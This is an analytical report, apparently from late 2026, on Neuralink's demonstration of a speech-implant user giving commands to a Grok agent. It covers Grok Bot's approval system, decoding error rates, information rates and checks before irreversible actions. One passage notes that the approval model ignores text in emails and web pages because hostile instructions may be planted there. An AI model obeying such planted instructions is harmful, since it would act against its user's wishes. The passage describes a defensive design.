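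Long tasks are harder because mistakes add up. If each action has probability p of being right and no mistake can be repaired, a task of n actions succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-action task succeeds 82% of the time at 99% per action, and 98% of the time at 99.9%. Agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so these numbers are pessimistic for a given p. Still, a task like opening YouTube is a very mild test because it may take only two or three actions.

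### The Grok agents of October 2026

"Grok" refers to a series of models and several products built on them. The newest model before the demonstration appears to have been Grok 4.7, which Deutscher (2026) covered in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. A model needs a program around it to operate a computer, and SpaceXAI offered two. Grok Build is a command-line coding tool. Grok Bot is a general agent for office work and errands, and it is the closer match to what Neuralink showed.

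SpaceXAI launched Grok Bot on 11 August as an early beta for paying subscribers. *Introducing Grok Bot* (SpaceXAI, 2026) describes it as a team of agents that complete whole jobs and come back only when something needs approval. Grok Bot was still in early beta on 20 September, when *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot is in early beta* (Godwin, 2026) described it as able to sign in to a user's digital tools and handle email and research.

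Grok Bot runs mostly in the cloud rather than on the user's computer. Cursor, a company known for its coding software, hosts it and gives each user a dedicated virtual computer isolated from everyone else's, according to its *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise*. Users chat with Grok Bot, check its work and give approvals through a program on their desktop or phone. SpaceXAI's *Use the computer and apps* describes the virtual computer as having a browser, a command line and a file system. Sign-ins carry over between tasks, and work continues after the user closes their laptop. The user can watch the clicks and typing in a preview and take control at any point.

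It can also connect directly to services such as Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack, with the same permissions as the user's own account. SpaceXAI considers these connections more reliable than clicking through a website, which matches OpenAI's advice.

Grok Bot can run commands on the user's own computer if the user allows it. *Grok Bot*, a guide by the software vendor Cua, describes installing an additional program that can click in local windows and that Grok Bot controls through these commands.

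This makes the agent in the video harder to identify. 凤凰网 names neither a product nor a model. The agent could have been Grok Bot with local access, Grok Bot's cloud computer shown on Shock's display, or something Neuralink's engineers built around a Grok model for the occasion. Even if it was Grok Bot, the model would remain uncertain, because Grok Bot can pass tasks to other companies' models, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5, according to SpaceXAI's FAQ.

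### What Grok Bot asks before it acts

SpaceXAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* describes the checks in detail. Its text dates from 23 November, almost four weeks after the demonstration, so some rules may have differed in October.

A feature called Auto Review, on by default, checks each action before the agent takes it. Most actions go ahead. When one needs the user's consent, an approval card in the chat shows the proposed action and its details. The user can allow it once, deny it, or in many cases allow all similar future actions. Users can also write up to 20 rules for actions the agent must always ask about and up to 20 for actions it may take freely. If two rules conflict, the stricter one applies.

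| Situation | What happens under the documented settings |
|---|---|
| Most actions on the cloud computer | Go ahead without a question |
| Action covered by an "Ask first" rule | Always waits for approval |
| Command on the user's own computer | Asks every time, unless the user changes the setting |
| Email the user requested in chat | Goes out once Auto Review allows it |
| Email from a scheduled routine | Waits as a draft until the user presses Send |
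| Payment with a saved card | Needs no separate approval |
| Passkey, bank verification or a CAPTCHA (a test for telling people from bots) the agent can't pass | The user takes over |

The row on requested email is relevant to Brad Smith's problem. Smith could read Grok's drafts before posting them, but a Grok Bot user who asks for a reply to a friend may find that the agent has already sent it, unless the request or a rule says to stop at a draft.

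Auto Review is also a model, and SpaceXAI warns users not to rely on it alone. It recommends giving the agent access only to what a job requires and putting limits in the request. In its example, the user asks for a draft budget change, forbids the agent to alter the campaign or message the agency, and tells it to show the figures and then seek approval. This 32-word request would take about 26 seconds at the 75 words a minute that Neuralink reported for one speech participant, which is bearable. At that participant's word error rate of 5.8%, however, it would contain nearly two wrong words on average, and losing the "not" from "do not change the campaign" would reverse the instruction. A standing rule avoids this because the user can set it up once and check it at leisure.

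Pressing "Allow" also takes more effort with a BCI than with a mouse, because the user has to move the cursor and click through decoded brain signals, or rely on a helper. The first time the agent asks to run a command on the user's own computer, the user can choose "Always allow", which approves every later command from all of the user's agents. Someone who finds each click tiring has more reason than most people to choose that option.

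Cards that come from a chat request do not expire on a timer, which suits users who respond slowly. But sending a new message closes any open card without carrying out the action. A stray sentence from a speech decoder could therefore cancel a pending purchase, though it could not approve one by this route. Auto Review ignores text in emails and web pages when determining what the user has asked for, because someone could have planted hostile instructions there.

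The agent cannot do everything for the user. For a passkey or a bank's verification step, SpaceXAI tells users to open the agent's computer, take control, complete the step and hand control back. Someone who cannot use their hands needs either a working cursor or another person in the room to do this.

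## What Neuralink showed in October 2026, step by step

A 72-hour hackathon at Kenneth Shock's home produced eight features, including the Grok agent. Neuralink presented them on 29 October 2026 in a thread on X and a video, "An Engineering Sprint For Speech Restoration". Most of the eight help Shock talk to people, and the agent is the only one that does a task for him. Reporters who paraphrased the company's account disagree about when the hackathon took place, how long Shock has been ill, and whether he tries to speak or only imagines speaking.

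### Kenneth Shock

Shock received his implant about nine months before the video came out. 凤凰网 gives his participant number as P21, which presumably counts everyone in Neuralink's trials. He was the second patient in VOICE, though TweakTown's *Elon Musk's Neuralink is now letting people talk with their minds* mistakenly calls him the company's second patient.

Sources also disagree about when he was diagnosed. Basenor's *Neuralink Helps ALS Patient Speak Again* gives the year as 2024. According to 凤凰网, he was diagnosed seven years ago, which would mean 2019. The later date is more likely. Basenor was writing about the post in which Neuralink introduced Shock by name, while 凤凰网 uses "seven years" loosely, for the time since his diagnosis, since he became paralysed and since he last phoned his wife. ALS weakens people gradually, so those three periods are unlikely to be the same length. He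 could also still say training sentences aloud after his operation, which fits a later diagnosis better. The seven years might run from his first symptoms, but doctors usually diagnose ALS much sooner than five years after symptoms begin.

It is unclear how much he can still move. According to its registry entry, VOICE accepts people with "impaired upper limb function", which need not mean complete paralysis. 凤凰网 calls him severely paralysed, yet describes him picking up his phone to call his wife. If he did pick it up, he still has some use of a hand, and the new features would be less well tested for people who have none.

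In his earlier videos, Shock used the implant to speak through a computer. TweakTown described real-time translation of brain activity into speech as still a goal. By October he was trading jokes with his wife over the phone, so the delay must have become short enough for that, although none of the reports gives a figure.

### The hackathon

Several engineers moved into Shock's house for the 72 hours, according to 凤凰网. Antipov says they watched him use the BCI in daily life, took suggestions from him and his family, and changed the software on the spot. Shock tried some of the changes within hours, and he called his wife using code the engineers had written that morning.

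Neither account gives an exact date for the hackathon. 凤凰网, writing on 30 October, places it "a few days" earlier. Antipov reports that the engineers kept improving some of the prototypes for weeks afterward, which is impossible if the hackathon ended only days before the video. His version is more plausible because it describes a specific stage of the work, and because a company needs time to edit a video. That would put the hackathon in mid-October at the latest. It may also have been part of a longer visit, since 凤凰网 reports that Neuralink described the phone call as one of the most memorable moments of the whole week.

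The later work makes it harder to tell which version of the code the footage shows. Antipov says the engineers built and tested most of the features during the 72 hours, but he doesn't list the ones they revised afterwards. The phone call seems to come from the hackathon, because the engineers were standing beside Shock when he made it. The Grok clip could show code from those three days or a version the engineers worked on for several more weeks.

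### The other seven features

Neuralink had already spent several months working on Bloom, its phone app for decoded speech, aiming to fit the whole speech decoder into a phone. Five of the new features extend Bloom or the iPhone it runs on.

Automatic speech detection probably matters most in daily use. Before the hackathon, Shock had to press a button before and after speaking. The new software uses his brain activity to detect when he starts and stops. 凤凰网 reports that it reacts within milliseconds, which is hard to believe, since UCSF's detector needed half a second to detect a start.

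The second feature is the live display, which shows both the strength of Shock's brain signals and their distribution across the implant.

A custom keyboard then puts his decoded words into any iPhone app. According to 凤凰网, people with ALS can hardly use Apple's own keyboard or Siri's dictation. The engineers tried several designs for correcting mistakes and chose one that shows likely alternatives above the keyboard. A speech decoder like Harrell's already ranks several candidate sentences before it picks one, so the alternatives may take little extra computation. 凤凰网 says only that Shock selects an alternative with his mind, which could mean a neural cursor, a spoken number or something else.

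Bloom also stays on the lock screen, through the iPhone feature that shows live sports scores and taxi arrivals. Shock can see whether his implant is connected and start speaking without unlocking the phone. This saves only a few steps, but someone who wants to add a remark to a conversation may have only a few seconds.

For phone calls, Bloom turns the decoded text into speech and sends the sound straight into the call. Гоменюк reports that this gives the other person good sound quality. If the voice were played through a loudspeaker instead, the phone's microphone would also pick up noise from the room. The engineers also tested an optional greeting that tells the person answering that the caller uses assistive technology, which could stop strangers from hanging up on a synthetic voice. Antipov mentions the greeting, but 凤凰网 leaves it out. Including it, there are eight features, not counting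 Bloom itself.

Shock's call to his wife was the most emotional part of the presentation. They had got to know each other through long phone calls, which his illness had ended. She laughed when she heard him, and they were soon teasing each other.

The engineers also took him to a busy café, where he ordered a coffee through Bloom without anyone speaking for him. The café was a better test than a quiet living room. The decoder has no microphone, so background noise can't drown out its signal, but other people's conversations may set off the speech detector by mistake. One successful order does not show how often that happened.

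### One command, from Shock to the screen

Губайловский's *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* (2026) reports that Neuralink calls the link to Grok an early demonstration of how BCIs could let people work with AI directly. Antipov reports that the company regards it as an experimental prototype. The table separates the company's account, as reporters give it, from inferences.

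| Step | Neuralink's account, as reported | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Shock forms the command | He says "Hey Neuralink" and a task in his mind | How far he also tries to move his mouth |
| Software detects speech | It recognises from brain activity when he is trying to speak | That this detector was running in the Grok demonstration |
| Software decodes the speech | It turns the signals into a command | That the command is text |
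| Software recognises the phrase | The phrase and a task together start the agent | That the software looks for the phrase in the decoded text |
| The task reaches Grok | The software passes a request to the agent | That the request contains no neural data |
| The agent acts | It carries out the task on the computer by itself | Which Grok product it is, and where it runs |

According to 凤凰网's description, the footage shows only the last step. The first five happen inside Shock's head or in software, where a camera can't record them.

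#### Forming the words

Reporters describe the first step in two ways. 凤凰网 reports that Shock imagines saying the phrase, without needing to open his mouth. Huxiu, in its commentary on VOICE, writes that the patient tries to speak and the device decodes the intention to say the words. Antipov and Губайловский use both descriptions.

The two can be partly reconciled. Shock's decoder learned from sentences he said aloud, then mouthed, then only imagined, so it may work with any of the three. Neuralink seems to have told him to imagine the words, while the speech detector, by most accounts, responds to an attempt to speak. Sensors on his face and throat could show whether he was also sending faint commands to his muscles, but none of the reports mentions such a test.

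In the motor cortex, inner speech looks like a weaker version of attempted speech, so someone who keeps adjusting his technique to strengthen the signal on the live display is likely to drift from imagining words towards trying to say them, perhaps without noticing. The demonstration is most accurately described as Shock silently and deliberately forming the words. It isn't good evidence that Neuralink can decode ordinary inner speech.

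#### Detecting and decoding them

Reporters list automatic speech detection and the Grok agent as separate features, and none says the two ran together in the clip. They probably did, because a wake phrase is of little use if the speaker has to press a button first. If Shock did press a button, the demonstration was less hands-free than it looked.

Once the detector registers speech, the decoder turns the brain activity into words. The broad stages are probably the same as in Harrell's system. Neuralink's figures of 75 words a minute and a 5.8% error rate may not apply to Shock.

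It is also uncertain which device decoded the command. Bloom runs on a phone, but the agent worked on a computer. Either the computer had its own copy of the decoder, or the phone decoded the command and sent it to the computer.

#### Recognising the phrase

Губайловский describes two steps, the phrase "Hey Neuralink" and then the task, while Гоменюк and 凤凰网 describe Shock saying them together. If the phrase and task form one utterance, the software can decode all of it, check whether it begins with the phrase, and send the rest to the agent. If Shock has to pause in between, the software must show him that it has recognised the phrase and then wait for the task.

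A check on the decoded text seems the more likely of the two phrase detectors discussed earlier. It takes a few lines of code once a decoder exists, and Shock would not have to train it. The engineers had 72 hours and seven other features to build, which would have been a good reason to choose the simpler method.

A decoder might write the company's name as "neural ink" or "neural link", which a text check would have to handle. The engineers could add "Neuralink" to the vocabulary or set the software to accept all three spellings.

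The phrase also addresses Neuralink, not Grok. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that Neuralink's software calls the agent only after recognising the phrase. If so, Grok receives nothing from Shock's ordinary conversation unless the software mistakes part of it for the phrase.

### What crosses to Grok

No report quotes Neuralink confirming that the agent receives text. Antipov comes closest, writing that the program recognises the brain activity, converts the signals into a command and passes the request to the agent. 凤凰网 writes that the BCI turns what Shock means to express into "usable input".

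Shock's system very probably sent the task to Grok as text, which it already produces for other purposes. According to Particle's summary of his earlier demonstration, the software converted brain activity to text and then to speech, and Antipov describes the same order for phone calls. The new keyboard needs text as well. An agent built on a language model can take a written task without modification, so the engineers would only have had to send it a sentence they already had.

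Grok couldn't use raw neural data unless someone had trained it on recordings from Shock's own implant. The data would also be far larger than the message. At 75 words a minute, "open YouTube" takes 1.6 seconds. In that time, an implant with 1,024 electrodes that counts spikes every 20 milliseconds produces about 82,000 numbers, compared with 12 characters of text.

The other realistic possibility is that the engineers sent Grok speech instead of text. Bloom can turn decoded text into a synthetic voice for phone calls, and the engineers could have sent the same audio to a version of Grok that accepts speech. Grok would then have to turn the speech back into text, which would add a delay and another chance of error for no obvious benefit. A viewer couldn't tell from the clip which design was used, but Grok doesn't receive brain activity in either one.

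The request may still include more than the task. Neuralink's software could add Shock's previous sentences to help the agent understand a command like "reply to her", or a list of alternative wordings in case the decoder chose the wrong one. The agent must also get information about the computer to operate it, usually as screenshots. None of the accounts covers any of this.

This makes some of the headlines misleading. Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink, insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) announces that Neuralink has connected the human brain to Grok. The implant most likely sends Grok a sentence, and the connection goes in one direction. Reporters describe nothing that passes from Grok back into Shock's brain, and he presumably sees the result on the screen. 凤凰网 compares the prototype with *The Matrix*, in which Neo learns kung fu through a cable in a few seconds, but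 in the film the information travels into the brain.

### What the agent did

According to 凤凰网, the agent took over the screen and went to YouTube. The article doesn't give the wording of Shock's task or mention a search, a video playing or any later step, so it supports at most the claim that the agent opened the website. It uses the same animated clip to illustrate the YouTube task and the phone call, so the clip adds little to the description.

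An ordinary voice assistant with a fixed list of commands could do that task. In 2023 a man with ALS was already choosing videos with a speech BCI that recognised only six words. An agent becomes useful when a task has many steps or something unexpected gets in the way, and 凤凰网's description of the clip includes neither. The only evidence that a general-purpose agent did the work is therefore Neuralink's own statement. There is no particular reason to doubt it, because such agents were widely available by October 2026 and are not difficult to connect to a source of text.

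The new part is that both the phrase and the text after it came from a person's motor cortex. This could be valuable for Shock even if each component already existed. But one short clip shows very little about how well the combination works.

### What is still undisclosed

Coverage in early November repeated the October material. Гоменюк wrote on 2 November that the engineers had successfully tested the agent on a patient, and Губайловский described the same features three days later. Neither reported a second participant, a longer task or any measurements of the agent. Euronews wrote that the company was enabling disabled people to control Grok, but the reports describe only one person, Shock, controlling it.

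The success rate is the most important missing number. Neuralink chose which attempt to show, and the reports don't include the number of attempts. If the whole chain worked only 30% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 83% (1 − 0.7⁵), so a system that usually fails could still produce a good clip. Decoding errors alone would make some attempts fail, even if the speech detector and the agent made no mistakes.

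The delay is also unknown, and an edited video can't reliably show it, but it can be roughly estimated from published systems. UCSF's detector waits half a second, and Harrell's decoder typically took 1.2 seconds to finalise a short sentence. If Neuralink's system had the same delays, Shock's task would reach the agent about 1.7 seconds after he finished saying it. The agent would then need time to examine the screen and choose each action, so a long task would take far longer to carry out than to request.

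Reporters don't identify the version of Grok or the machine it ran on. If the agent ran in the cloud, the task and probably pictures of the screen left Shock's house, and the prototype would stop working whenever his internet connection failed. Neuralink has described the speech detector's purpose, but reporters don't say how many false starts it makes per hour, what share of attempts it misses or how the engineers trained it.

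It is also unclear whether Shock could check a command before the agent acted on it. The new keyboard lets him replace a wrong word, but reporters describe this only for text in iPhone apps. The prototype might show him the decoded task and wait for his approval, or it might send the task as soon as he stops speaking. Sending it immediately would be quicker and look better in a video, but he would have no chance to catch a mistake until the agent had started work.

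The reports also don't explain how Shock could stop the agent. When he falls silent, the speech detector turns off the decoder, but that may not stop an agent that already has its task. He might be able to say "Hey Neuralink, stop", but the same detector and decoder would have to work a second time. He might also be able to use a cursor, if his implant gives him one. During the hackathon, an engineer could have stopped the agent with the mouse.

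## Delegating a task compared with steering a cursor

Suppose someone with an implant wants to watch a film called *Otters of Shetland* (an invented title) on YouTube. With a cursor, they click the browser icon, a YouTube bookmark and the search box, type the 18-character title on an on-screen keyboard, press Enter and click the film in the results, for a total of 23 selections. To have an agent do it, they say ten words in their mind: "Hey Neuralink, find and play Otters of Shetland on YouTube."

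### Timing one task

Neuralink has published no timings for its agent, so the times below are calculated from speeds measured in other tests, mostly with different people.

Noland Arbaugh's best cursor score is equivalent to about 1.2 seconds per selection, so the five clicks take 6 seconds. Brad Smith's 12 words a minute is about one character a second, at the typist's standard of five characters per word, so the title takes 18 seconds. Allowing two seconds after each click for the page to load and the user to find the next button adds another 10 seconds.

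A ten-word command to the agent takes 8 seconds at 75 words a minute, the rate 凤凰网 reported for one speech participant. Detecting and finalising the command adds about 1.7 seconds, as estimated earlier. The agent then needs around five actions, at a guess of four seconds each.

A third method uses the cursor for the buttons and decoded speech for the title. It needs one extra click to paste the words into the search box.

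| Method | What the user produces | Time the user is busy | Time until the film plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor alone | 5 clicks, 18 characters | 34 s | 34 s |
| Cursor and decoded speech | 6 clicks, 3 words | 23 s | 23 s |
| Agent | 10 words | 8 s | 30 s |

The agent finishes barely sooner than the cursor, and the difference is well within the uncertainty. Its advantage is that the user works for 8 seconds instead of 34. The mixed method finishes first because it removes the spelling, which is the slowest part, and doesn't wait for an agent to process each screen. If the agent needed only two seconds per action, it would finish in about 20 seconds, slightly sooner than the mixed method.

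The result depends heavily on typing speed. *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis* gives average typing rates, with word prediction, of 30.8 characters a minute for T5, 24.0 for T6 and 13.6 for T9, a man with ALS. At those rates, the title alone would take 35, 45 and 79 seconds. Nearly a fifth of T9's selections were the backspace key. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports speeds of up to 22 words a minute with a newer BrainGate system. At that speed, the title would take 10 seconds.

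The tablet study also timed people searching for and playing YouTube videos. Nine attempts took between a minute and a half and nine and a half minutes, with medians of about three minutes and 14 clicks. The participants chose their own topics and had to return to the home screen at the end, so those times include choosing and perhaps some watching. Even in her quickest attempt, T6 clicked only about once every six seconds. She evidently spent most of her time reading, deciding and waiting, so 34 seconds is optimistic for anyone who doesn't know exactly what they want.

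All three of those participants could still talk, as can Arbaugh, so any of them could give an agent the same command through an ordinary microphone. Decoding the command from the brain matters for people who have lost their speech, as Kenneth Shock largely has.

The agent's advantage is much clearer on longer tasks. Suppose a user says "Hey Neuralink, unsubscribe me from every shop that emailed me this month", and there are 30 shops, each needing four clicks. Under the same assumptions as before, doing this with a cursor would take about six and a half minutes, while saying the sentence takes 10 seconds. The agent would need eight minutes at four seconds per action, but the user could do something else during that time.

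### Does the agent widen a narrow channel?

凤凰网 argues in its report on the prototype that the number of electrodes and the speed of decoding limit what a BCI can do, and that an agent multiplies what each thought achieves without adding electrodes. It says that steering a cursor takes tens or hundreds of small steps that the user has to watch throughout, while the user states the intent only once when using an agent.

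Cursor control already has a score in bits per second, so comparing speech with it requires an estimate of the information in English. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made one in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter. A letter carries less information when it is easier to guess, and his results came to roughly one bit per character.

Language models can play the same game. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an entropy of 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits, per token, the chunk of text that a model predicts at each step. A token is three or four characters, so this is again about one bit per character. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) tested four models and found values within Shannon's bounds when the models had 100 characters of preceding text. The values kept falling as the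 models were given more text.

At 75 words a minute and five characters a word, a speech decoder produces 6.25 characters a second, so it conveys about 6 bits per second.

| Channel | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink's cursor record | 11.3 | Measured on a grid |
| Arbaugh's best cursor score | 8.0 | Measured on a grid |
| Decoded speech, 75 words a minute | about 6 | Calculated, one bit per character |
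| Casey Harrell's cursor | 2.9 | Measured on a grid |
| Typing with a cursor, 12 words a minute | about 1 | Calculated, one bit per character |

On this estimate, decoded speech conveys no more information per second than a good cursor. The estimate could be too low, because a command with no text before it is harder to predict than a sentence in the middle of an article. At two bits per character, the rate would be 12.5 bits per second.

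Other ways of counting give higher estimates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites 39 bits per second for natural speech across 17 languages. If that corresponds to conversation at 150 words a minute, 75 words a minute would carry about 20 bits per second. But the 39-bit figure takes little account of how well earlier words predict later ones, and an agent that knows English well can predict a good deal. Decoded speech therefore probably carries between half and twice as much information per second as the best cursors.

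The bottom row of the table shows why speech still feels much faster. Selecting a letter on a keyboard with about 32 keys takes five bits of pointing, but the letter conveys only one bit of English. Speaking the words avoids that waste and makes entering text about six times as fast, even without an agent.

The agent's own contribution depends on how many selections it replaces. At five bits each, the 23 selections for the otter film require about 115 bits, while the ten-word command requires about 50. For the 30 shops, the 120 selections require 600 bits and the command about 60. The agent therefore roughly halves the information the user must supply for the short task and cuts it to about a tenth for the long one.

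The agent already has some of the missing information, such as what a search box looks like and how unsubscribing usually works, and the inbox contains the names of the shops. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) describes the same thing in conversation, where a short sentence can convey a lot because the two speakers share a language, a history and a situation, and the words only need to refer to what they share.

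So 凤凰网 is right that an agent gets more done per sentence, but the channel carries no more information than before. The agent fills in whatever the user leaves out, and it can get this wrong. For example, a user going through the inbox by hand might have kept the emails from one favourite bookshop, but an instruction covering "every shop" doesn't include that exception.

More electrodes may not let people communicate much faster either. Jiang discusses a survey by Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who found that people convey only about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as typing and memory. They suggest, half in jest, that typing through a Neuralink implant with a huge number of channels might eventually be about as fast as making a phone call. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* notes that the 10-bit figure is contested. If it is roughly right, better implants will mainly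 reduce errors and effort, and people will have to accomplish more with each word to do more per second. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which sets neural interfaces aside, reaches a similar conclusion about people who talk to agents aloud. It puts the ceiling for speech at around 20 bits per second and predicts that further gains will come from expressing more intent with each word.

### How the errors differ

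Cursor errors are usually small. In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click* (Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues, 2025), Harrell selected the correct square in 93% of 1,263 trials. Of the 111 clicks that missed, 96% landed less than half a square from the target. A user who narrowly misses can still click "Delete" instead of "Open", but sees it happen.

When a speech decoder narrowly misses a word, it picks one that sounds similar but may mean something very different. For example, "fifteen" and "fifty" require similar mouth movements, so confusing them could send the wrong amount in a bank transfer.

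Neuralink's word error rate of 5.8% gives each word a 94.2% chance of being right. If errors struck words independently, the chance of getting a ten-word command completely right would be:

0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55

So 45% of commands would contain at least one error. The calculation is useful as a warning, but the independence assumption is unrealistic.

Errors tend to come in groups. A few seconds of poor signal can spoil several words in a row, and a language model that has chosen one wrong word is more likely to choose others that fit with it. At the same word error rate, more commands are completely correct when errors are grouped. If each faulty command had two wrong words on average, 71% of ten-word commands would be completely correct. With three, it would be 81%.

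Harrell's corrections are a partial check on whether word errors occur independently. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he changed 31,557 words in the 23,566 sentences he corrected, or about 1.3 per sentence. If each word independently had a 5.8% chance of being wrong, ten-word sentences with at least one error would average almost the same number. But he probably corrected the sentences that needed only a small change and gave up on the garbled ones, so the true average for faulty sentences is likely higher.

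Errors are also more common on unusual words, which matters more for commands. Suppose that in the otter command "Otters" and "Shetland" each have a 20% chance of being wrong and the other eight words about 2%. The average is still 5.8%, and 53% of commands would still have no errors. But the title, which the agent can't guess, would be wrong 36% of the time.

One advantage of commands is that, after recognising the wake phrase, the software could favour words like "open" and "play", which should lower the error rate.

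#### What an agent can repair

An agent can correct an error when only one reading makes sense, as when "fined and play" must be "find and play". If the film's title comes out as "Otters of Shut Land", YouTube's search will probably find the film anyway, and the agent can check the result against the request.

Whether the agent can spot a wrong name depends on what else is on the computer. If the decoder writes "Joan" for "John" and the address book contains no Joan, the agent has good reason to suspect a mistake. If the address book contains both names, the sentence looks normal. Errors such as "fifteen" for "fifty", "Tuesday" for "Thursday", or a missing "not" also look normal, because nothing on the screen contradicts them.

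The decoder might have rated "Joan" and "John" as almost equally likely, but an agent that received only the top-ranked sentence would not have that information. If the software also sent the second-ranked sentence, the agent could ask which name the user meant.

#### What an error costs

At a 55% success rate, a user who had to repeat every faulty command in full would need 1.8 attempts on average. If the software showed the decoded text and the user rejected bad versions before the agent started, the otter film would take about 41 seconds, allowing two seconds to read each attempt. If the user noticed the errors only after the agent had finished, it would take about 54 seconds. Both are slower than the cursor's 34 seconds, but that figure assumes no typing mistakes, and many decoding errors would be harmless.

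A quick check before the agent starts is therefore worth the time it takes, even when a wrong action would be harmless. Jiang treats this check as part of a BCI's real speed. Software may decode a word that the user considered and rejected, so a decoded word becomes the user's own expression only once they have recognised and approved it.

### Which tasks suit which method

The cursor is better when the user can show what they want more easily than describe it. Alex, Neuralink's second participant, drew his charger mount in design software. To have an agent draw it, he would have had to state every length and angle, which he might not have known until he saw the shape on screen. Browsing without a fixed goal is similar, because each page can change what the user wants to see next.

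Delegation is too slow for fast games such as World of Warcraft, which one Neuralink participant plays with his implant, according to ForkLog. A sentence takes seconds to say and another second or two to decode, and by then the monster he is fighting has moved. In chess he would have plenty of time to tell an agent which piece to move, but an agent that also chose the move would be playing the game for him. Physical movement needs continuous control too. Tesla North reports that Nick, another Neuralink participant, used his cursor to feed himself with a robot.

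An agent is better when one rule covers many steps and the user doesn't care how they are done. Examples include filling in a form with details already on the computer and collecting the same figure from twenty web pages.

| Task | Better method | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing | Cursor | Showing a shape is easier than describing it |
| Action game | Cursor | Spoken commands arrive too late |
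| Browsing for pleasure | Cursor | The goal changes along the way |
| Playing a named video | Either | There are only a few steps |
| Unsubscribing from 30 shops | Agent | One sentence replaces about 120 clicks |
| Paying a bill | Agent, then cursor | The user needs to check the name and amount |

A cursor gives constant feedback and is also easy to interrupt. If the user stops moving the cursor, the task stays where it was until they return. An agent keeps going until it finishes or is told to stop, so a user who looks away may not recognise the screen when they look back.

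Better displays could help with that. *Leverage Laws* notes that an agent can tell its user far more per second than the user can tell the agent, because people take in a picture or chart much faster than prose. For instance, an agent could show a thumbnail of the otter film before playing it. But the paper also warns that better output can't fix an exchange when the user's instructions are the bottleneck. If the thumbnail shows the wrong film, the user still has to say the title again.

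The strongest argument for delegation is that it saves effort. Many people with ALS tire easily, and six minutes of clicking may use up energy they wanted for a conversation. People with poor cursor control stand to gain the most. T9, whose slowest video search took more than nine minutes, would have had much more to gain from an agent than Arbaugh. The saving is smaller if the user doesn't trust the agent and watches every click.

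Some people will prefer to steer the cursor even when it takes longer. For someone who has lost most of their independence, doing a task themselves can matter more than finishing it quickly. T6 said that controlling the tablet felt "more natural than the times I remember using a mouse". Neuralink says that within hours of first using his implant, Alex had beaten his best speed and accuracy with any other assistive device.

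### Using speech and a cursor together

Harrell already combines the two every day, without an agent. To search Wikipedia, he moves the cursor to the search box, clicks, says the words he wants, and pastes in the decoded text. He can also reuse a sentence from a list of recent ones. After his team added cursor control, he used it for an average of two hours a day.

He takes turns between speaking and steering because speaking slows his cursor control. Singer-Clark and Hou's team asked him to move a cursor to a series of targets, and on some trials a beep told him to say a word at the same time. He typically needed 3.5 seconds to reach a target in silence and 4.5 seconds when he had to speak. In other blocks he heard the beep but had been told to ignore it, and his times stayed at 3.5 seconds, so the speaking itself slowed him down. The researchers reanalysed the recordings without the electrodes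 that responded to speech, but this didn't restore his control.

An earlier study of implants in the hand area found no such interference. A person with a speech implant may therefore have to choose between talking and using the cursor. An agent has an advantage here that the timings above don't measure. Once Harrell had handed over a task, he could talk to his family while the computer worked.

To use the agent, the user only needs to alternate between speech and the cursor. They could say the task, read the decoded text and click to approve it, then take over with the cursor whenever the agent reached a choice that depended on taste. Saying the task would be faster than entering it with the cursor, and approving it with a click would guard against a wrongly decoded word at the step where it could do the most damage.

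Someone without a cursor could use a small set of fixed commands, like the six in *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control*. One command out of six carries at most 2.6 bits, which is enough for "yes", "no" or "stop" but far too little to name a film. That system was about 91% accurate, so a single word would not be safe enough to approve a payment, and the software might require the same answer twice.

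Whether a speech implant can also control a cursor seems to depend on exactly where the electrodes are. Harrell has four arrays, and a decoder using just one steered almost as well as one using all four. Two other arrays worked best for speech, and one of those was nearly useless for steering, though all four picked up clicks. If other people's brains are organised in the same way, a surgeon who places electrodes only where speech signals are strongest could leave the patient able to click but not to point. Neuralink's threads could cover a similar mix of areas, but it is unclear whether Shock's do.

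## Wrong commands, hostile instructions and private thoughts

Someone who hands a whole task to an agent can't catch mistakes by watching a cursor, so the software needs other checks. Each check takes time or effort, and the user may have little of either. Reports of Neuralink's Grok prototype don't describe any such checks. Engineers could step in during a demonstration, but a person using the system alone at home couldn't rely on that help.

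### Checking the command before the agent starts

An agent may receive a task its user never gave because the software wrongly detected the wake phrase or misread the words that followed. Showing the decoded text on screen guards against both errors, but how well this works depends on what the software does when the user doesn't respond.

The software could display the task for two seconds and then start unless the user cancels. This takes almost no effort when the decoder is right. But false activations tend to come while the user is doing something else, such as talking to a visitor, and the agent would then start work with nobody looking at the screen. If the software instead waits for approval, a stray sentence does no harm, but the user has to confirm every command, including the correct ones, with a click or a "yes".

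Asking the user to confirm a task by saying "yes" in their mind protects against wrong commands less than it seems to. Suppose the software wrongly accepts a task 1% of the time and wrongly detects a "yes" 1% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would happen once in 10,000 cases. But the errors may share a cause. A lively conversation that set off the speech detector is probably still going two seconds later, so the true figure could be much closer to 1%. A click made by trying to squeeze a hand is safer because it depends on a different pattern of brain activity.

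### Asking before irreversible actions

Approving a task doesn't settle every detail. A user may approve "tell John I'll come on Tuesday" without knowing which of two Johns the agent will pick. Another check just before the agent sends, pays, deletes or publishes something can show the user the full name, the amount or the finished message.

Asking about every action would make the agent nearly as tiring as a cursor. A simple rule for when to interrupt is:

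q × L > c

Here q is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the time the user would need to correct it, and c is the time the check takes. If 2% of actions are wrong and a check takes three seconds, the agent should ask only when a mistake would take more than 150 seconds to correct. Opening the wrong video takes less time than that to correct. A private message sent to the wrong person can't be undone, so the agent should always ask before sending a private message.

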